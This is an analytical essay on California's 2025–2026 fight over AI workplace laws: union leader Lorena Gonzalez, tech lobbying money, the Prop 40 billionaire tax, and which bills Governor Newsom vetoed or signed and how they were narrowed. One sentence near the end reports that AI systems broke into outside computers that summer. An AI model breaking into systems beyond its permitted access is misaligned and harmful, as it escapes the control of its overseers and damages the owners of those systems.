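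Money might also change legislators' votes without changing an election. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators see a company's "war chest" and worry about facing it in a future race. This is plausible but very hard to test. California doesn't make lobbyists disclose which officials they met or tie their spending to particular bills, so nobody can use the state's lobbying reports to check Gonzalez's claim that industry lobbying killed her bill on workers' right to know about AI tools.

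A politician could have reasons to resist such bills even without taking money from Meta. California faced a projected $18 billion deficit in early 2026 and increasingly relied on AI for tax revenue. Julie Salley, a consultant to an Assembly committee on privacy, told students that she wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession, especially one planning to run for federal office.

The companies' money evidently doesn't let them block every bill the federation backs. In May 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions announced that its AI bills had passed their first house despite "Major Big Tech, Corporate Business Opposition". Gonzalez told KQED that most of her bills get through the legislature. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Newsom then signed limits on using AI to fire or monitor workers. He did so in a year of record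 technology spending on legislative races. That spending may matter more from now on, because the nine business-backed Democrats hadn't taken office when those bills passed.

### What the polls show

Gonzalez told KQED that opposition to unregulated AI is "absolutely bipartisan", and that legislators' votes don't reflect it. Union leaders made a similar case in February 2026, when Johnson cited three polls. In a Gallup poll released in September 2025, 80% of Americans wanted regulation to protect them from AI, even if that slowed innovation. Surveys by Carnegie California and TechEquity in late 2025 found that a vast majority of Californians wanted protections.

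Gallup's result is strong evidence on the general point because the question mentioned a drawback, and 80% is far more than one party's voters could account for. The TechEquity survey needs more caution because the organization campaigns for AI regulation. It spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying. Its survey isn't necessarily wrong, but advocates choose which questions to ask.

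None of this shows majority support for a particular bill. Someone who wants protection from AI may be thinking of fake videos, privacy or children's chatbots, and may have no view on whether a manager should have to review a firing. Slower innovation is also a vague drawback, and people might answer differently if asked whether they would pay more for deliveries to keep a driver in every truck.

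The polls also don't measure how much people care. California's voters distrust AI and billionaires, as Wolffe noted, but still elected most of the candidates supported by technology money. A legislator can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of voters hold if few of them base their vote on it. That helps explain the gap between opinion and law, and it lets lobbyists, who do care a great deal, influence legislation.

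### Proposition 40

For Gonzalez, the billionaire tax was a more direct test of whether money could overcome public opinion. Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% tax on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). SEIU-UHW, a health care workers' union, put it on the ballot, and nearly all the revenue would have gone to health care.

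Gonzalez told KQED that a one-time tax was needed mainly to keep hospitals open. Federal law had cut funding for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, while giving billionaires a tax break. She said about 150,000 jobs were at stake in California and dozens of hospitals would probably close. She called the tax a "bandaid" until a new Congress and president could restore the money. She also tied the tax to AI, saying that some of the people getting richer were spending money against politicians who want AI rules.

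She made some concessions. She would have preferred to keep the measure off the ballot, and had talked to Newsom's chief of staff early on about a way to do that. She called it "a rational argument" that such a tax should be national. She answered the objection that billionaires would leave by saying that they would have had to leave already to avoid the tax. That addresses the worry about this tax, but a founder might reasonably doubt that a state would impose such a tax only once, and SEIU-UHW now plans to try again in 2028.

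Unions were split over the tax. CalMatters' *California’s Major Unions Battle Over Campaign Cash, Political Influence This Election Season* reports that leaders of the California Teachers Association objected to being left out of the revenue. They also worried about their own measure, which would make permanent a surtax on high incomes worth as much as $15 billion a year. Gonzalez replied that most rank-and-file teachers understood the need to fund health care, and that the leaders of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions had spoken in favor of the tax at her federation's convention.

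In August 2026, Gonzalez complained that the first advertisement against Proposition 40, from the California Business Roundtable, was untrue, and pointed to a fact check by the Sacramento Bee. Voters rejected the measure in November. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and CBS News said the campaign broke California's spending record for a tax measure.

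The spending gap fits her account, but it isn't the only explanation. Walters (2026) argued in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* that Californians have a long record of rejecting tax increases. They did approve the surtax on high incomes in 2012, but Proposition 40 was a newer kind of tax, and Newsom, Becerra and part of the labor movement opposed it. Its support was only in the 50s in late summer, so it might well have lost even if the campaign had been cheaper.

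The defeat of a wealth tax is weak evidence about AI rules. Gonzalez had told KQED that a loss wouldn't make her worry much about the wider progressive movement. She said she would have worried more if organized labor and the state Democratic Party had refused to support the tax, because that would have meant they were out of touch with young people.

### What the blunt posts are for

Gonzalez attacks rich opponents by name online, and did so long before AI was the subject. In May 2020, when Elon Musk threatened to move Tesla out of California over pandemic closures, she tweeted an expletive and his name. She said afterwards that she could have put it less aggressively, but that nobody would have cared if she had. Her opponents can buy $90 million of television time, so a post that newspapers repeat for free is useful to her. It probably also reminds legislators that crossing her has consequences.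 Capitol Weekly called her one of the most respected and feared members of the legislature during her time there.

In her July 2025 post about "boys with soft hands", Gonzalez mocked the abundance movement, which takes its name from a book that New York Times columnist Ezra Klein co-wrote. She ended the post with "Real men aren't scabs", using the insult for people who work through a strike. Newsom has embraced the movement's call for faster approvals. IVN reported that some of the movement's supporters also favor aligning with Big Tech, which may be part of why Gonzalez treats them as opponents.

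Her critics in that quarrel think unions are an obstacle to growth. The writer Josh Barro told a gathering of centrist Democrats in June 2025 that when a policy in New York stands in the way of abundance, a union is very often behind it. He later argued in an essay that abundance in Democratic cities would require fighting unions. Gonzalez's post mocked people who hold this view but didn't answer their argument, and Barro's complaint would apply to some of her own proposals, such as requiring a driver in self-driving trucks. Her mocking style works well for rallying union members, but it is less suited to winning over Democrats who like unions and also want cheaper housing and freight, and her bills need some of those Democrats' votes.

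## The dispute with Governor Newsom over vetoed bills

Between 2023 and 2025, Newsom vetoed three automation bills that Gonzalez's federation strongly supported: two on driverless trucks and the first No Robo Bosses Act. In 2026 he signed a weaker version of the No Robo Bosses Act and three other bills the federation had sponsored. Gonzalez can fairly call that a win, though the laws require much less of employers than the bills originally did.

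### The truck bills

The truck bills would have required a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks on public roads. Newsom vetoed the first, AB 316, in September 2023. He wrote in his veto message that the bill was unnecessary because existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the technology. Gonzalez called the veto shocking and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California. Newsom vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024, and another attempt failed in 2025, according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*.

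Newsom and Gonzalez were mostly arguing about different things. The Department of Motor Vehicles can judge whether a truck is safe without a driver, but it does not decide whether the driver should keep the job. Supporters had also presented the bills as safety measures, which made it easy to reply that safety regulators could handle the matter. That was a weak position for Gonzalez because she wants a person in the cab even if the computer drives better.

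The truck bills were also hard to soften because they dealt with whether a truck must have a driver, which left little room for compromise. Legislators can more easily narrow a rule about notices or data until a governor accepts it.

### The veto of SB 7

Newsom had more to object to in SB 7, which would have required employers to notify workers, including independent contractors, when they deployed or used an automated decision system. The bill defined this as software that scores, ranks or recommends in a way that guides or replaces a human decision. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, it would also have required notices to job applicants and banned some uses of the software. An employer that used such software to fire someone would have needed a human reviewer and corroborating evidence.

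Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He accepted that unregulated software can harm workers in some circumstances, but he found the bill unfocused and overly broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*. He objected to its notice requirements, to how broad its restrictions were and to its overlap with the state's privacy rules. Mondaq reports that he also objected to its overlap with employment and discrimination law.

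Newsom's best objection was to the notices. A requirement to announce every scoring tool would cover plenty of harmless software, and workers who get a dozen such notices will probably stop reading them.

The point about overlap was weaker. California's civil rights regulators had new rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect on October 1, 2025, less than two weeks before the veto. But those rules deal with discrimination, so they don't help a worker whose score is wrong if the software makes the same mistake about everyone.

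Business groups made similar complaints about the 2026 successor, SB 947. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* said the bill regulated "low-risk applications" and created legal risk for employers that use modern management tools. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out that the bill's wide definition covers tools nobody markets as AI, and that the bill applies to employers of every size. A ten-person company therefore has the same duties as Amazon, although it is less likely to need software for firing decisions.

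Before the veto, Gonzalez had answered the charge of overreach in her letter urging Newsom to sign SB 7, saying that the bill banned no technology. Newsom signed the federation's other priority bills that year, so the veto wasn't a general break with labor. But the veto left the unions without the AI law they had campaigned for hardest, and they took the argument outside California.

### The threat about 2028

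On February 4, 2026, Gonzalez and Shuler held their news conference near the state capitol with the heads of five state labor federations. These included Iowa's, traditionally an early state in presidential primaries, and those of Georgia and North Carolina, which want to vote earlier, according to CalMatters. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) also mentions Nevada. The union leaders said Newsom couldn't run a successful presidential campaign if he failed to limit AI at work, and they pointed to his closeness to Silicon Valley.

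The choice of states made Gonzalez's warning about unmotivated volunteers more serious, because unions can work for another Democrat in a primary. A threat to stay home in the November 2028 general election is not entirely credible, since unions are unlikely to help a Republican beat Newsom.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that California under Newsom had dealt with AI more broadly, and in a way that favored workers more, than any other state, according to San Jose Inside. That could be true without satisfying the unions, because few states had done anything. The columnist Walters (2026) wrote that unions had assumed AI's effects would be bad while those effects were still uncertain, and that fear is a huge motivator in campaigns.

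### The executive order of May 2026

Newsom's next big step on the subject was an executive order on May 21. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), the order would help workers, small businesses and communities prepare for the disruption AI "will bring". Gonzalez's federation answered that mass job loss was not inevitable.

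Much of the dispute stems from that difference. An official who expects the disruption will work on retraining and benefits, while Gonzalez wanted the state to limit what employers could do in the first place.

Besides addressing retraining, the order told a state agency to recommend, by October 15, ways to change AI companies' incentives. According to the law firm Reed Smith, these could include mandatory programs that direct part of the companies' revenue to beneficial uses of AI, which raises the possibility of a state levy. Most of the order's other deadlines also fell in October, a few months before Newsom leaves office, so his successor will decide what happens to many of the recommendations.

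### Seven bills out of nine

September 30 was Newsom's last day to act on bills from his last scheduled session. Unions had asked him to sign nine bills on AI. By Johnson's count, he signed seven and vetoed two. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of the same article, one of the vetoed bills would have banned replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected health care workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation.

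Newsom did sign AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals in charge of decisions about patient care. But a nurse who has the legal authority to make the final decision may still be afraid to use it, and the retaliation bill addressed that fear.

Gonzalez praised Newsom more warmly in some places than in others. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, quotes her on SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883, saying he had "shown the country how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work". The California Federation of Labor Unions published nearly the same statement but opened it with "When working people organize, we get results." She told CalMatters that Newsom was "catching up" with public opinion and starting to lead. She also said of SB 947, "It should be a stronger bill."

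These statements are consistent. Gonzalez credited Newsom for signing and her members for making him do it. That day she also asked for regulation of AI in health care and more human oversight.

### What the bills lost on the way

The successive versions on CalMatters' pages *SB 947*, *SB 951*, *AB 1331* and *AB 1883* (all 2026) show how far the legislature cut all four bills before Newsom received them.

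| Bill | In earlier versions | As signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 947 | Covered contractors; gave workers a copy of 12 months of their data; let them sue | Covers employees only; gives them a description of their data; public officials enforce it |
| SB 951 | 90 days' notice when AI displaced 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less; first claim on other jobs; back pay if the employer gave no notice | Extra details in the existing 60-day notice of mass layoffs; a state report on AI and hiring |
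| AB 1331 | Banned monitoring in off-duty areas; let workers leave tracking devices behind when off duty; let them sue | Covers bathrooms only; public officials enforce it |
| AB 1883 | Restricted facial and gait recognition and guesses about religion or disability; let workers sue | Bans AI tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system |

SB 951 was narrowed the most. The existing layoff law covers workplaces with at least 75 people and defines a mass layoff as one affecting at least 50 of them within 30 days. If a company replaced 30 customer service workers with a chatbot, the early version of SB 951 would have given them three months' warning and, at companies with more than 100 workers, first claim on other openings. Under the law Newsom signed, they get nothing unless the company is closing or moving the site.

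When AI is a substantial cause of a larger layoff, the employer has to list the number of jobs, the occupations, the tasks it will automate and the type of system. The state will publish quarterly totals. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The signed law instead asks for a report by January 2028, which may include advice on whether to require such notices.

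AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms, which should cover heat mapping, but it also lets an employer check its tools for a worker's "one-time entry and exit". An employer with both times can work out how long the worker stayed. Perhaps this exception was meant only to allow ordinary door badges, but its wording seems to permit the timing Gonzalez complained about.

AB 1883 is relevant to Gonzalez's example of tone monitoring at Kaiser. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls there, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scores empathy. The law's ban on inferring an "emotional state" might cover such a score. Kaiser could argue that its software rates how a call sounds rather than how the nurse feels, and the law is unclear on this point. The law also exempts tools that ensure safety, an exemption employers may try to interpret broadly.

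SB 947 still requires a notice when an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or fire someone. Unlike SB 7, it does not require a notice before the software comes into use.

The human review requirement also became easier to satisfy. Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. An early version of the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions, according to an analysis on the California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)*. Under the signed law, the reviewer can corroborate the software's output with the same data that produced it, and online customer reviews count as supporting evidence.

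That is a serious weakness, because if a faulty scanner records too few packages, a manager who checks the score against the scanner's records will find that they agree. The law doesn't require the manager to look further, though a conscientious one would.

### One firing under three sets of rules

Software at a hypothetical warehouse ranks the staff by output each month. It puts one worker, who has no union, near the bottom and recommends dismissing them.

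Without a special law, an employer can act immediately on software's recommendation to fire a worker. California employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, as long as they don't break another law, such as the ban on discrimination. The worker may never learn that software was involved.

SB 7 would have required the employer to tell the worker that it used the ranking system. A human reviewer would then have had to find corroborating evidence before the employer could fire the worker. Both requirements would also have applied to contractors.

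SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers only employees. The bill doesn't require advance notice of the ranking system. If the employer relies mainly on the ranking, a person must corroborate it, and if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. When the employer fires the worker, it must explain in a separate written notice that it relied mainly on software and that a person checked the result. The notice must also name a contact. The worker can ask for a description of the data and can complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces labor law. The bill no longer includes an appeal process or a right to sue.

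The law does not define "primarily". A manager who glances at the ranking, adds a line about attitude and signs the form may say the ranking was only one factor. In that case the employer does not have to give notice and needs no corroboration.

Under the law, once someone shows in an enforcement case that the employer used software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. But a worker who never got a notice may not suspect anything and so may never complain.

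The penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer that fires one worker. A court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. CDF Labor Law says the Labor Commissioner can also seek to have the worker reinstated, which would matter more to most workers than a fine paid to the state.

SB 947 helps employees considerably if their company follows it honestly, but much less if the company doesn't.

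### Why Newsom signed this time

The best evidence is for narrower drafting, at least for SB 947. Newsom objected to the notices in SB 7, and SB 947 doesn't require notice before use. He also objected to broad limits, which the legislature cut, and to overlap, which SB 947 reduces by excusing employers who follow its notice rules from similar notices under most other state laws. The privacy agency's rules remain in force. Mondaq reported before the bill passed that supporters had revised it to address his concerns.

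SB 947 passed the Assembly 53 to 14, a wider margin than SB 7's, but Newsom had already shown that he would veto a bill that passed by a comfortable majority.

The effect of union pressure is harder to assess. The February threat covered the whole package, and Newsom still vetoed two of the nine bills, so it wasn't enough to get everything signed. It may have made him more willing to sign the others, and it may have kept legislators working on bills they would otherwise have dropped, which the final signatures wouldn't show.

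Newsom's presidential ambition is hard to separate from that pressure, because the unions had much less to threaten him with if he wasn't running. He visited South Carolina, an early primary state, in September. But people already expected him to run when he vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. On the day of the signings, he wouldn't say whether he had set a deadline for deciding, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He had recently told CNN that he wouldn't run if Kamala Harris did. The unions didn't offer him an immediate endorsement either. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson it was too soon to discuss one.

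Another explanation, which has little to do with labor, is that Newsom had good reason to sign AI bills of many kinds. AI systems had broken into outside computers that summer, and concern about the technology was widely reported. He signed the labor bills in the same month as more than a dozen bills to protect children from technology and others on data centers and the monitoring of AI models. The day before the labor signings, President Trump had announced a voluntary accord with technology companies, and Newsom attacked him for the lack of federal rules.

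Most likely, the cuts made the bills acceptable to Newsom and politics made him want to sign something. The public record doesn't show how much each mattered, because it doesn't include his private talks with Gonzalez or the companies, or show which cuts his office asked for. No one can know whether he would have signed SB 947 in 2025 or an unchanged SB 7 in 2026.

Supporters outside the federation judged the result much as Gonzalez did. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) quoted Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called it "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" with much more left to do. Merchant added that the laws were among the only AI protections for workers in the country, so it didn't take much to be among the strongest.

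A news search found no newer statement by Gonzalez on AI, or on what she expects from the governor who takes office in January 2027. Even if no new bill passes, she will need that governor to appoint a Labor Commissioner who will enforce SB 947. It says the commissioner "may" enforce it, whereas earlier versions required enforcement.
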